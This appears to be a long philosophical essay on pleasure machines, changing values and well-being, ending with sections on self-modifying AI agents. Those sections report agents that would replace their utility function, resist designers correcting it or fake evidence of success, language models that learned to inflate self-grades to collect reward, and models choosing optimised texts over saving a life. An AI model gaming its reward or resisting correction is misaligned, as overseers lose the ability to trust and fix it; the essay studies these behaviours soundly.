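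Inglis asks in a subtitle whether the machine would be suicide or nirvana, and a respondent's answer may depend on which she imagines. If all her thoughts, memories and interests would disappear, she may suspect that nobody would be left to enjoy the bliss. She would then be refusing to die, which a hedonist can accept as a good reason. Nozick called plugging into the experience machine a kind of suicide, but that description is more plausible here, because the experience machine's user at least seems to herself to have a life.

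People may also fail to imagine the pleasure. They have some idea of what it would be like to write a great novel or fall in love, because they have done similar things or read about them, but hardly anyone has felt intense pleasure that was not a response to anything. They can easily picture something like a warm bath and imagine getting tired of it, although a machine that works as described would never bore its user. In Weijers's survey, about a third of those who refused Nozick's machine had rejected some part of the story, and a story about pure pleasure seems at least as hard to accept.

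Status quo bias is hard to rule out for the same reason. De Brigard could ask his students to imagine they were already on a machine, because the life they knew might have been the simulation. But nobody reading a questionnaire can believe she has spent her life in pure bliss. Researchers could instead describe a stranger who has alternated between ordinary life and pure pleasure, and ask which he should keep. If most people chose ordinary life for him, status quo bias would be a less likely explanation for why people refuse pure pleasure.

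When Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill, acceptance rose from 29 to 53 per cent, which helps to narrow down what people object to. The rise may be partly because pills are familiar. But the pill also left people in the real world, since it changed how they felt and not what they perceived, somewhat as amphetamines do. According to the encyclopedia, people were therefore choosing between pleasure and having feelings that suit the situation, rather than between pleasure and reality.

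About half of these respondents were therefore willing to accept artificial pleasure when they could keep their existing lives. This suggests that many who reject a pure pleasure machine object to losing everything else, not to the artificial source of the pleasure. Pearce's plan to raise people's moods would presumably attract more of them than the surgeon's electrode would. The comparison is indirect because Inglis ran one survey and Hindriks and Douven ran another, with different stories.

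### From refusals to what is good

The argument from these refusals to what is good for people is an inference to the best explanation, so it is weaker the more likely people would be to refuse even if hedonism were true.

Let *R* be the observed refusals, *H* hedonism, and *V* the view that something besides pleasure is also good for people. The refusals multiply the odds of *V* against *H* by

*P*(*R* | *V*) / *P*(*R* | *H*)

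To take invented numbers, if people would be 90 per cent likely to answer this way under *V* and only 10 per cent likely under *H*, their answers multiply the odds in favour of *V* by nine. But if habit, fear and confusion would make the same answers 60 per cent likely under *H*, they multiply the odds by only one and a half. The argument over biases matters so much because it affects how strongly the answers support *V*.

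Hedonists can argue in several ways that *P*(*R* | *H*) is high. One is Silverstein's account of how people learn to want the truth. Hewitt adds that treating friendship or knowledge as an end in itself may be the best way to get pleasure in the actual world, so hedonism itself may justify the attitude that makes people refuse. Barber and Feldman, whom Stevenson cites, argue more simply that people who believe hedonism is false will refuse the machine even if hedonism is true. Their refusals reflect their beliefs about the good, which may be wrong.

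Each explanation fits some of the surveys better than others. Status quo bias can't easily explain why 73 of 81 people chose reality for Cosker-Rowland's Boris, because neither life was his default. The freebie problem can explain that result, but not the widespread rejection of Inglis's machine, where a great deal of pleasure was at stake. Failures of imagination could explain much of Inglis's result, but are less likely to explain why people would rather keep their real friends than have improved copies. A hedonist can combine these explanations, each plausible where it applies, but the view that people care about several things, and trade them against pleasure, explains all of these results with fewer assumptions.

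That is a conclusion about what people value. We can infer from it what is good for them only if we assume they are fairly reliable judges of that, and the surveys give some reason for doubt. The same offer can look good or bad depending on where the story starts and whether it involves a tank or a pill. The encyclopedia suggests that most people might one day accept the experience machine, as virtual reality becomes more familiar. If they did, it would be more natural to conclude that unfamiliarity had caused many of the earlier refusals than that reality had stopped being good for people.

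Surveys in which most people favour the machine are no better as evidence for hedonism. Weijers concludes only that his story about Boris doesn't strongly support or undermine theories on which experience is all that matters. His students chose a life full of striving, grief and remarkable adventures, and they may have wanted it for all those things.

The respondents were also mostly students at English-speaking universities or Americans who answer questionnaires online, and none of them was facing a real machine. Smith thinks this makes the surveys hopeless, because people can't imagine themselves actually about to make the decision. But according to the encyclopedia, a person who isn't frightened may judge more clearly. Both could be right, since fear distorts some judgements and people make others carelessly when the choice isn't real. Even a calm, careful respondent, though, is judging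 a pleasure she has never felt, based on desires that the machine might change.

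## Whether old or new values should judge the change

The botanist dreads the operation, and the surgeon promises that she will be glad of it afterwards. Her dread and her later gladness can both be sincere, and neither has to come from a mistake about what the current does. To decide whether the electrode would be good for her, we have to know whether to go by her values before the operation, after it, or some combination.

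### Before and after

In most decisions, it is clear which values apply. Someone choosing a route to work compares the routes by what she believes and wants at the time. The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs thinks people should decide the same way even when a choice will change what they want. The same standard appears in formal work on agents that can modify themselves. By this standard, the botanist should refuse the operation. The pleasure and her future gladness count in its favour only as far as she now cares about them.

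But the same reasoning counts against almost every change of values. As *The Desire Machine* explains, a desire leads a person to bring about what she wants, so losing the desire makes that thing less likely. Someone who wants coffee every morning can expect to drink less of it if she stops wanting it, which is a loss by the standard of her present desire. By the same logic, a child who wants to be a firefighter should dread becoming a contented tax accountant. A defender of the old values can answer that the child also wants to be happy, and accountants can be happy. But the botanist wants to be happy too, and that desire counts in favour of the electrode.

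*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes two pension offers that show what is right and wrong in this standard. Erik can pay an extra £50 this month for a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip now but probably won't then, and his present taste for rollercoasters seems a poor reason to pay. Fernando can bind his pension scheme to give a tenth of his payments to effective charities once he retires, although he knows that by then he will prefer to give the money to his children. Fernando's present values seem to deserve more weight than Erik's, because he thinks the charities matter, not just that he would enjoy giving to them.

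If we judge by the later values, the accountant poses no difficulty, because he likes his work. But by this standard any change that leaves its subject content is acceptable, including the desire machine. We can also end up mistaking an attachment for evidence that the choice was good. In another of Pettigrew's cases, Deborah has a virus that would give a child she conceived now an extremely high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the danger passes, though she will have a different child. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and would not exchange it for any other. Her gladness would be natural and admirable, but it gives her no reason to conceive now. The botanist will just as predictably be glad of the operation afterward, whether or not it was a good idea.

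Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who wrote about life-changing decisions, suggested asking which values a person would prefer to have. This would let people grow. In Pettigrew's example, Giang values seriousness in everything but would like to care a little more about frivolity, and he expects to do so if he spends more time with his friend Gail. The botanist has no wish to become someone who wants only the current, so her refusal stands. However, wishes about one's own values can change along with the values. Once she has the electrode, the botanist will presumably want to stay as she is, so we still have to ask whether her earlier or later wish has authority. The proposal also has trouble with ordinary growing up, because a five-year-old has no wish to become someone who cares about pensions.

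### Mill's judges

John Stuart Mill thought that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by all or almost all people who have experienced both, as long as they don't prefer it out of a sense of duty. A satisfied pig may disagree with a dissatisfied human being about which of them is better off, but Mill did not count the pig's opinion because the pig knows only its own side of the question.

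Before the operation, the botanist is like Mill's pig in knowing only one of the two pleasures, since she has never felt the current. Afterwards she seems better qualified to judge, because she has felt the current, remembers the mosses, and prefers the current. But Mill thought that people who abandon higher pleasures for lower ones have usually lost the capacity to enjoy the higher ones, through hardship or lack of use. The operation destroys the botanist's capacity in an afternoon. She remembers that mosses used to delight her, but she can no longer enjoy them, so her preference isn't a choice between two pleasures open to her.

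Suppose the surgeon instead runs the current for a month, then removes the electrode and restores her old interests. She has now experienced both ways of living, but if she says "never again", that may be because of her restored values, just as her altered values made her beg him not to stop. She also has to judge the pleasure from memory, and people remember that a rollercoaster was thrilling far better than they remember the thrill itself. And she may change her mind repeatedly, as Portenoy's patient did about her thalamic electrode.

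Dale Dorsey proposes relying on people's judgements of the lives they are actually living, which removes the problem of memory. But *The Desire Machine* points out that each person then has only one such judgement, so she cannot use it to compare two lives.

Mill's test works better for a milder device. Smart's office worker uses his electrodes for a few hours in the evening and still takes an interest in his job, so he keeps the capacity for both kinds of pleasure. If thousands of people like him could have as much current as they wanted and settled on an hour a day, that would be good evidence about the best mixture. The botanist could learn much less from their choice about a device that destroys the interests a judge needs, because nobody could stay on that device and still meet Mill's conditions for judging it.

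### What she can't know in advance

L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that the usual way of deciding fails for some choices even before any conflict between old and new values arises. These choices lead to experiences that teach a person something she could not have learned otherwise and change what she cares about most. Paul's main example is having a first child, and another is becoming a vampire.

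People normally decide by imagining what each possible future would be like for them. Paul thinks that someone who has never been a parent can't do this for parenthood. Parents' reports don't solve the problem, because averages leave out what the experience would be like for her. If she can't assign a value to one of the outcomes, she can't work out which choice has the higher expected value. The botanist's choice about the surgeon's electrode seems to be of the same kind, since she has never felt anything like the current and it will replace her most important desires.

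Paul's own solution is to ask instead whether to discover what the new life is like. A woman who wants to find out what parenthood is like can rationally have a child, however it turns out. The botanist may be curious about the current too, but curiosity is one of the interests she will lose, so she would stop caring about her discovery once she had made it.

Some philosophers think Paul exaggerates the problem, because someone can learn how good an experience is without learning how it feels. Pettigrew treats the unknown value as another uncertainty. For example, a woman deciding whether to have a child might learn that 40 per cent of parents similar to her value parenthood at 2 and 60 per cent value it at 4. She can then use the average, 3.2. This assumes that other people's numbers mean the same as her own would.

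Another reply is that the unknown part may not matter enough to change the result. Suppose a woman gives her partner's wishes 40 per cent of the weight in her decision, money 35 per cent, and what parenthood feels like 25 per cent. Her partner wants a child, and the money is evenly balanced. Having a child then scores 0.40 + 0.175, or 0.575, before she considers the feeling. Even if the feeling counts entirely against having a child, remaining childless scores only 0.175 + 0.25, or 0.425. The botanist can refuse on similar grounds if her friendship and her book now carry more than half the weight, although the operation will change her weights.

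A perfect preview would solve Paul's problem, which is a lack of information, but it would leave open the choice between old and new values. The botanist could feel for one minute exactly what the current is like, know for certain that she would be glad of it for the rest of her life, and still wonder whether that gladness is a good reason to choose it.

### Each self judges the life it leads

Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, imagines someone who knows that he will prefer being single if he marries and being married if he stays single. If he judges by the values he will have after choosing, either choice will seem wrong. Bykvist's solution is for him to compare how much he would like being married if he were married with how much he would like being single if he were single, ignoring how he would feel in each life about the other.

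*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist, 2007) sets this out in a grid. Each row shows how one possible self rates every life, with positive numbers for lives that self favours and negative numbers for lives it dislikes. The botanist's grid might look like this.

| Who is judging | Life with the mosses | Life on the electrode |
|---|---|---|
| The botanist who stays as she is | 7 | 1 |
| The botanist on the electrode | 2 | 10 |

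She should refuse the electrode if we judge by her old values, in the top row, and accept it if we judge by her new ones, in the bottom row. Bykvist uses the diagonal, which rates each life by the values she would have while living it. She would rate a life studying mosses 7 and a life on the electrode 10, so on his view the electrode is better for her. Her present dread of it, the 1 in the top right corner, doesn't count.

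Bykvist reaches this view by showing that two attractive principles conflict. One is that a life is good for someone if she favours it while living it. The other is that if she would prefer one life to another whichever of them she was leading, the preferred life is better for her. Suppose, for example, that in life A she would be indifferent to A and dislike the thought of B, rating A at 0 and B at −2. In life B she would like both, but A slightly more, rating A at 8 and B at 6. She prefers A either way, so A is better for her by the second principle. But by the first principle only B is good for her, because she would like B while living it and be indifferent to A while living that.

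He gives up the second principle because comparing two lives can leave out what matters most, which is how someone feels about the life she leads. Someone might hate two lives equally if she led the first, rating both at −20, but love them equally if she led the second, rating both at 20. It would be absurd to tell her that the choice makes no difference. This is a strong argument for considering how people feel about the life they have. It is less clear that their feelings about the alternatives should never count, especially when they are about to give up one life for another.

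More information would not necessarily make the possible selves agree. Bykvist grants that a bachelor may lose interest in marriage when he learns that he wouldn't value it once married. But someone who thinks marriage is sacred wants to be married even if he will stop thinking so, and someone who wants to be honest wants this even for a future in which he no longer cares about honesty. Likewise, the botanist can know everything about the current and still disapprove of the person it will make her.

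Bykvist's model leaves out some features of her case. He assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each life, and he explicitly sets aside conflicts between attitudes held at different times and the value of creating new desires. The surgeon's offer involves both. Bykvist also counts only informed, coherent and autonomous attitudes, if the theory of well-being requires this. A critic could say that an attitude produced by an electrode isn't autonomous, but the critic would then have to explain why upbringing is a better source of attitudes, given that nobody chooses the childhood that makes them love mosses.

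### Adding up the selves

Pettigrew gives the present self a say in the lives she may never lead. He treats a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves, and combines their values much as a committee might combine its members' scores. If *U*ᵢ is the value that self *i* gives to an outcome, the value for the whole person is

*U* = Σ *α*ᵢ*U*ᵢ

where each weight *α*ᵢ says how much that self counts, and the weights add up to one. She uses her present beliefs to estimate how likely each outcome is, and chooses whatever has the highest expected value.

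Pettigrew thinks a person should sometimes give weight to the values of her past selves too, as when she benefits now from sacrifices they made. But suppose Blandine wanted for years to be a musician, has lost all interest in it, and now wants to study physics. If friends invited her to join a band on the same day a university offered her a place, few people would tell her to join the band for the sake of the person she used to be. Pettigrew also thinks future selves should usually get less weight the fewer of the person's current memories and values they share, though he thinks rationality alone places few limits on how much weight each self gets.

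Suppose the botanist has ten years left. If she stays as she is, she will rate every year 7, for a total of 70. If she accepts the electrode, her old values will survive for the first year. She will feel the current but still miss her friend and her book, so she will rate that year 1. Her new values will then take over, and she will rate each of the other nine years 10, for a total of 91.

We can give extra weight to the first year, when her present self is still there to judge. If it counts *w* times as much as each later year, staying scores 7*w* + 63 and the electrode scores *w* + 90. Staying scores higher only if *w* is more than 4.5. In Pettigrew's terms, the present self needs more than a third of the total weight.

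| Assumption | Stay as she is | Take the electrode |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 70 | 91 |
| The first year counts 4.5 times | 94.5 | 94.5 |
| The later self's 10 is worth only 5 to the present self | 70 | 46 |

A third of the weight is a lot for one year in ten, but not outrageous for the only self making the decision. If she had forty years left instead, the electrode would score 1 + 390 against 280, and her present self would have to count more than 19.5 times as much as each later self to prevail. This multiple rises with the length of the life because her later selves on the electrode can outweigh her by number alone, although they are there only because she agreed to the operation.

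Another weakness of Pettigrew's rule, which he points out himself, is that its results can depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. In his example, someone is thinking of adopting a child called Sophie, who may be an introvert or an extrovert. His tastes will follow the evidence, so he will come to value whichever temperament he expects her to have. If he describes the outcome only as becoming Sophie's parent, adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If he separates the two temperaments and the ways his beliefs might develop, adopting scores 0. Pettigrew recommends describing outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of the selves will care about. For the botanist, that includes the exact quality of a feeling she has never had, so Paul's problem returns.

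### What the ratings measure

In the last row of the table, the later self's 10 is worth only 5 on the present self's scale. The nine later years then add 45, for a total of 46, and staying is clearly better. If every year counts equally, the electrode is better only when the later self's 10 is worth more than about 7.7 to the present self.

This is different from giving the later self less weight, which changes how much her opinion matters but not what it is. Suppose the scales match but each year under the new values counts half as much as the first year. The weighted sum is again 46, but the total weight has fallen from 10 to 5.5, so the average is about 8.4 a year, still better than 7. If the scale is wrong instead, her opinion itself needs correcting, and we divide 46 by ten full years to get 4.6.

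A person's choices don't fix this scale. If we halve all the later self's ratings, or add 3 to each, she will rank every option and gamble exactly as before, so we can't tell from her choices whether her best life is a 10 or a 5. Pettigrew compares adding ratings from different selves to averaging the earth's temperature with readings in Celsius from the northern hemisphere and in Fahrenheit from the southern. The problem is especially serious when the totals are close. In one of his examples, Aneri is choosing between a police job and a conservation job. She now values conformity only slightly more than directing her own work, but police training would make her value it more. The police job would then suit her very slightly better than the conservation job would suit her present self, so a tiny error in the scale would reverse the result.

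The zero-one rule lines up the scales by giving each self's worst option 0 and her best option 1. If we compare only the two lives, staying scores 10 over ten years, because she gets her favourite every year, and the electrode scores 9. But this result depends on the assumption that every self cares equally about getting her favourite, which we should doubt if the surgeon has told the truth about the current.

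Bykvist thinks people make such comparisons all the time, as when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He adds that some comparisons need no common scale. If the botanist were so depressed that she disliked her present life, but she would like life on the electrode, then by his standard the electrode would be better for her whatever the units. But she likes her present life and would also like life on the electrode, so her case needs a common scale.

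The difficulty goes deeper than units, because the ratings may not measure the same thing. A person's point of view can make something good for her in at least four ways:

- *Hedonic states* are feelings of pleasure and displeasure, whether they come from a warm bath or from an achievement.
- *Felt desires* draw her attention towards something, as hunger does, or drive her away from it, as fear does. She can feel them without acting on them.
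- *Belief-like preferences* are judgements that one thing is better than another. Someone may judge a 10 per cent chance of dying tomorrow better than a lifetime of severe pain, without feeling any craving as she thinks about it.
- *Choice-based preferences* consist in what she deliberately chooses or would choose.

What a person chooses can differ from what he enjoys and from what he thinks he should choose. An addict, for example, may keep choosing a drug that he hardly enjoys and thinks he should give up.

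The botanist's 1 for her first year on the electrode is a belief-like preference. She feels the current, which may be wonderful, but judges that a life without her friend and her work is hardly worth having. The later self's 10 is a report of how good the current feels. So the total of 91 adds scores that measure different things, and halving the second number doesn't change what it measures.

We could try using one kind of rating throughout. If we count only felt value, the first year should also score about 10, because she feels the same current, and the electrode's total rises to 100. A hedonist will accept this, but it assumes what he was trying to show. If we count only judgements, the later self may be too absorbed in the current to make any, and then nine of the ten years have no score.

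We may be able to compare the feelings of the botanist's earlier and later selves, for instance by how strongly they hold her attention, though we have seen that attention is an imperfect guide to pleasure. A common unit for judgements is harder to find. A utilitarian who has saved many lives but told several lies may judge her life far better than that of a man who has never lied, while he judges his far better than hers. Each thinks the stakes are much higher on their own view, and there is no obvious way to decide how many lives saved equal one lie avoided. The botanist's values before and after the operation may differ as much as these two people's do.

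We seem to have some view about which life is better for the botanist, even without a way to put both lives on one scale. Richard Arneson observed that if two such lives are incomparable, the friends of someone who takes a desire-changing pill by accident should be neither glad nor sorry for his sake. But hardly anyone would be so calm if the surgeon mixed up his patients and operated on the botanist by mistake.

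### When a desire disappears

We feel sorrow for her partly because of what she used to want. With the electrode on, she no longer minds that the book is unfinished, so we have to ask whether losing the desire to finish it harmed her or only meant that the desire no longer counts toward what is good for her.

If a desire counts only while someone has it, it no longer counts once she loses it. In *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, Mariqueo-Russell (2023) examines a version of this view on which a satisfaction matters in proportion to the desire's strength at that moment. He objects that it makes a driver's sudden, furious wish to shout at another motorist matter more than her moderate, years-long wish to finish a book. Worse, if we count satisfactions second by second, a ninety-minute football match gives 5,400 of them, while reaching the summit of Everest gives one. By the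 same count, the botanist would get about 284 million satisfactions from nine years on the electrode and one from finishing her book.

Mariqueo-Russell would instead count a desire's average strength over the person's life and how long she has had it. This protects the book from a passing rage but not from the surgeon, because after forty years on the electrode the botanist will have wanted the current more strongly, and for longer, than she ever wanted to write about mosses.

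Her present attachments need a different kind of protection. John Rawls described people who would drop any loyalty or conviction for the sake of more satisfaction as "bare persons". It is hard to see how such a person could cherish a friend, since she would exchange the friend for someone or something else if the offer were good enough. The preference-affecting view rules out this kind of exchange, because it holds that creating a desire just to satisfy it has no value. It also explains why refusing the electrode isn't like smoking in youth and ignoring the lungs one will have at sixty. Whatever the smoker does now, he will still want to breathe at sixty. But if the botanist refuses the electrode, she will never come to want the current, so her refusal will leave no such desire unsatisfied.

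The argument resembles a familiar one about replacing people. Most of us think it would be wrong to kill someone painlessly and replace her with a happier person, because the newcomer's happiness doesn't make up for the victim's loss. If a person's values are a large part of what makes her who she is, then replacing nearly all of her desires at once may partly replace her with someone else.

The preference-affecting view has more trouble explaining why it is good for children to develop new interests. One answer is that they are discovering dispositions they already have. Before a child has ever touched a violin, her brain is already such that she would love to play it. But the botanist's brain is also such that she would love the current. If dispositions to enjoy things count, the electrode satisfies one of her strongest. Defenders of the view have to count only some dispositions, or explain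 the value of the violin in another way, perhaps by the friends and skills it will bring the child.

An example from Dorsey makes it hard to hold that losing a desire merely ends its claim to be satisfied. Faith, an air force pilot, has long wanted to be an astronaut. She has one set of tests left and would pass them, but she could instead take a pill that would make her prefer to remain a pilot. If losing a desire were harmless, it would make no difference to her interests whether she fulfilled this one or got rid of it. Yet taking the pill seems a bad mistake. It would seem much less of a mistake if she were certain to fail, because the pill would then spare her years of disappointment.

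Bykvist's distinction between desires that depend on their own survival and desires that don't can explain much of this. Someone who wants coffee tomorrow usually wants it only if she will still feel like it. If she stops wanting it, she loses nothing else she cared about, and the same is true of Erik's rollercoasters. Most childhood ambitions are probably like this too. The boy who wants to fight fires assumes he will go on wanting to, and wouldn't insist on a career he had come to hate. But Fernando wants to help the charities even if he stops feeling like it, and the botanist wants to be a good friend even if she stops wanting to be one. Because she cares about her friend, losing that desire would also mean losing something it was meant to protect, even if she never noticed.

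So not every change is bad by her old values, because many of them allow for change. But judging by old values still seems to rule out too much. A young man may want to remain a strict believer even if he stops believing, and later leave his church after years of reading and argument. He wanted this whether or not he would keep wanting it, but his desire depended on beliefs that he now has reason to think were false, so it should count for less in judging his change. The botanist will have no such reason to discount her old desire, because the current changes what she wants without showing her anything about mosses or friendship that she had overlooked.

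## Artificial agents that can reach their own reward

The botanist has no agreed rule for deciding whether to judge the operation by her old values or her new ones. The designer of an artificial agent that can rewrite its own goals has to settle this question, because the agent's program must determine whether it compares possible futures by its current goals or by the goals it will have in those futures. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out what an agent will do under each rule.

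### Three kinds of agent

In their model, an agent acts, observes the result and acts again, without end. A utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1, based on what has happened so far. Later steps count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step counts nine tenths as much as the one before, so the value of a future is

*V* = *u*₀ + 0.9*u*₁ + 0.81*u*₂ + …

where *u*ₖ is the score *k* steps from now. A steady score of *u* adds up to *u*/(1 − 0.9), or 10*u*. Each time the agent acts, it can also choose the utility function it will use from the next step on. Real agents would have less freedom, but a safety result that holds for this agent also holds for them.

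Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its current function, but predicts its own behaviour as if changing the function would make no difference to what it does.
- A *realistic* agent also scores the future with its current function, and it correctly predicts that its changed self will pursue the changed goal.

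"Hedonistic" is a technical label here for an agent that aims to give high scores later, whether or not anything feels good to it. Its rule resembles Bykvist's diagonal, which rates each life by the values the person would have while living it.

The paper's example is an intelligent program that plays chess through a text interface. It submits moves such as "Knight F3" and gets back the state of the game and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. Its utility function is the latest reward. The designer expects it to look for good moves, but a bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

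Suppose that the program earns an average of 0.6 a step by playing, for a total of 6. If it makes the change, its new function will give every step a 1, for a total of 10, and it will stop trying to win. The old function would score this idle future at 0.1 a step, since a few of the program's moves would still be legal, for a total of 1. Leaving out the step that the change itself takes, the three agents compare the options like this:

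| Agent | Expected total if it keeps its function | Expected total if it changes it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | change |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | keep |

The hedonistic agent makes the change, and then only has to stop anyone from changing its function back. In Everitt and colleagues' worst case, it cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect scores, and could be hard to stop. It might instead not care whether anyone shuts it down. The ignorant agent expects to go on playing chess either way, so it has no reason to make or avoid the change. If it does make the change, its old function scores the resulting future at 1. The realistic agent sees that its changed self would stop winning games, and refuses.

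Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of changing itself and judges the future by its current utility function. Their proof for the realistic agent goes one step at a time. If the agent is already acting as well as possible by its original function, choosing a successor that would respond worse to some observation would lower the expected total, because every observation in the model has some chance of occurring. The agent can avoid that loss by staying as it is, so it never chooses such a successor. The same reasoning applies to any successor it does choose. It may still make harmless changes, such as switching to a faster program that behaves the same way.

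Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved something similar. An agent will keep its utility function if it changes itself only for a strict improvement, and if nothing in its environment can read or alter its program. Hibbard thought the first condition was reasonable, since an agent has no reason to change itself for no gain. But the condition matters in the chess example, where the ignorant agent faces a tie, 6 against 6. It keeps that agent safe even though the agent doesn't understand the danger. Everitt and colleagues dropped the condition and showed that a realistic agent is safe however it breaks ties.

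These theorems show what an agent with given values will choose, not which values it should have. An agent built to count blades of grass would protect its goal as firmly as one built to cure disease. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a drawback, because a realistic agent will resist if its designers want to correct a mistake in its original function. If they meant the function to change as the agent learned more about what they wanted, the agent will prefer to stop learning.

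For the same reason, the result is not an argument against hedonism about well-being. If the botanist were a realistic agent who cared only about how her life felt, her current values would favour a pleasant enough electrode, and she would accept it. She has reason to refuse only because she currently cares about her friend and her book. But the theorem does show that her refusal needn't come from fear or habit, because an agent with neither would also refuse a change that would defeat its current goals.

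### Keeping the goal but faking the evidence

The realistic chess program won't replace its utility function, but it could still cheat by altering the chess software to report a win after every move. Its current utility function is the latest reward, so it would score that future at 10 and make the change. Everitt and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't cover this kind of cheating. They use the word "wireheading" only for such cheating and treat changes to the utility function as a separate problem.

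The two kinds of cheating correspond roughly to two of the imagined machines. An agent that replaces its utility function is like someone on Forrester's desire machine, who approves of whatever happens. An agent that feeds itself false wins is more like someone on Nozick's experience machine, whose desires stay the same while the evidence changes. Keeping one's values protects against false evidence only if those values are about the world rather than the evidence.

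Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace its observations with any others it likes, and argued that an agent that maximises observed reward will use it. To prevent this, Hibbard proposes defining the utility function in terms of the agent's model of the world. He compares this to his concern for his dogs, which are out of sight but which he believes are resting in the kitchen. He cares whether they are well, not just whether he has pleasant evidence about them.

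In one of Hibbard's examples, an agent scores a point whenever its action matches the next value of an on-off variable. By watching the variable, it can predict three steps out of four and has to guess the fourth, so it averages 0.875 points per step. If it keeps the delusion box on, it has to guess every time, and its average falls to 0.5. It therefore leaves the box off, but only because it needs the information. Hibbard notes that in a perfectly predictable world, an agent that had learned the pattern would gain nothing by continuing to look. By contrast, a person who cares about a friend may want to stay in touch even when there is nothing left to find out.

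### Systems that learn to cheat

Tomasik suggested that many agents may avoid wireheading, either because they don't know how to do it or because they are smart enough to see that it would defeat their current goals. He added that experiments might prove him wrong. Systems that learn by trial and error can fit neither case, because they may come across a shortcut to reward without being able to work out how it will affect their goals. Training also changes a system's dispositions according to the rewards it has received, without letting the system judge the change by its earlier standards.

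Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in a sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds. In the control condition, the reward was an external score of the model's answer. In the second condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade didn't affect the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward.

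In the last condition, if honest work can earn at most *r* a step, with *r* less than 1, and a model can always award itself a 1, then doing so earns at least 1 − *r* more per step. When Llama graded itself on summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition.

Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average self-grade minus accuracy. On summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grades set the reward and 0.55 when they didn't. Since both conditions used the same prompts, the difference of 0.37 must come from the model's control over its reward. The remaining 0.55 may not all be overconfidence, because the external score measured how many words a summary shared with a reference summary, and a good summary in different words could get a low mark. Inflation was much smaller, about 0.20, for film reviews, where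 the right answers were clear. Mistral got about 75 per cent of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so learning to cheat didn't always stop a model from learning the task.

This clearly shows that training can reward faking a measure, at least in models of this size. It doesn't show that either model wanted a high grade. Training made high grades more likely because they came with high rewards, and it would have done the same for any other behaviour that came with high rewards.

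In Africa and Ting's experiment, cheating really was the best way to earn reward. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, studied a case in which it wasn't. A simulated agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. It also had three needs, for exploring, grasping and opening, which grew over time. It earned extra reward for relieving them, somewhat as an animal enjoys eating when it is hungry. Each need started at 0.5, and Metoyer measured the agent's total drive, *D*, by adding up the squares of the needs, so *D* started at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The extra reward at each step was the fall in *D*. Over an episode of *T* steps, these rewards add up to

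(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + (*D*₁ − *D*₂) + … + (*D*ₜ₋₁ − *D*ₜ) = *D*₀ − *D*ₜ ≤ 0.75

with *t* = *T* at the end of the episode. All the terms in the middle cancel. If a need grows back, the agent loses reward, and relieving it again only makes up for the loss.

Metoyer then gave the agent a button that reset all its needs to zero. Because of the ceiling, pressing it all day could earn at most 0.75. On each of 200 sampled layouts, the agent following the best route Metoyer checked pressed the button once or twice, still reached the goal, and earned at least 1.46. This agent resembles Smart's office worker, who uses his electrodes and still does his job.

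The agents didn't learn to do this. With the button, 2 of 80 training runs learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In another task, none of 20 runs succeeded with the button, and all 20 succeeded without it. When Metoyer replayed the agents trained on the first task, they collected 93 to 96 per cent of the maximum reward available from relieving needs, but less than half of the total reward available on the best routes.

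These agents behaved almost at random, unlike Olds's rats, which pressed frantically. An agent choosing randomly among its seven actions would press the button on about 14 per cent of steps, and the trained agents pressed it on between 6 and 27 per cent, depending on the settings. Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that even random pressing kept the agents' needs low, so that frequent small rewards drowned out the rare reward for reaching the goal.

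Charging for each press solved the problem:

| Cost of each press | Runs that learned the task | Share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

Metoyer had predicted that only 3 of 20 runs would succeed at a cost of 0.1. In the same setting, agents with no needs learned the task in 11 of 20 runs, so a satisfaction signal that the agent could fake was worse than none. Agents with needs but no button learned it in all 20 runs.

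The results come from two simple tasks and one learning algorithm, but they show that a limit on the reward doesn't guarantee that a learner will use a shortcut sensibly. They also show that a learner's final behaviour can be a poor guide to which behaviour would earn it the most reward. We have the same difficulty with rats and human patients, except that nobody can calculate the best policy for them.

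### Texts that models chose over saving a life

*AI Wellbeing*, a 2026 study by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, examined what 56 language models seem to like and dislike. The researchers measured "functional wellbeing" in several ways, including the models' choices between pairs of experiences, their reports about themselves and the tone of their answers. These measures agreed more closely in larger models. The researchers also optimised texts and images to increase the models' expressed preference for them. In contrived settings, models chose such a text over saving a human life.

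One of these texts describes warm sunlight through leaves, the smell of baked bread, soft grass under bare feet and a loved one's hand. The centre's newsletter, *New Research on AI Wellbeing*, reports that models preferred inputs about cosy afternoons to curing cancer. The result has several possible explanations, though it looks like the botanist's choice, with a model giving up something important for bliss. The text could give the model something of felt value, the model could have a stable preference for it, or the researchers could only have found a way to exploit their own measure.

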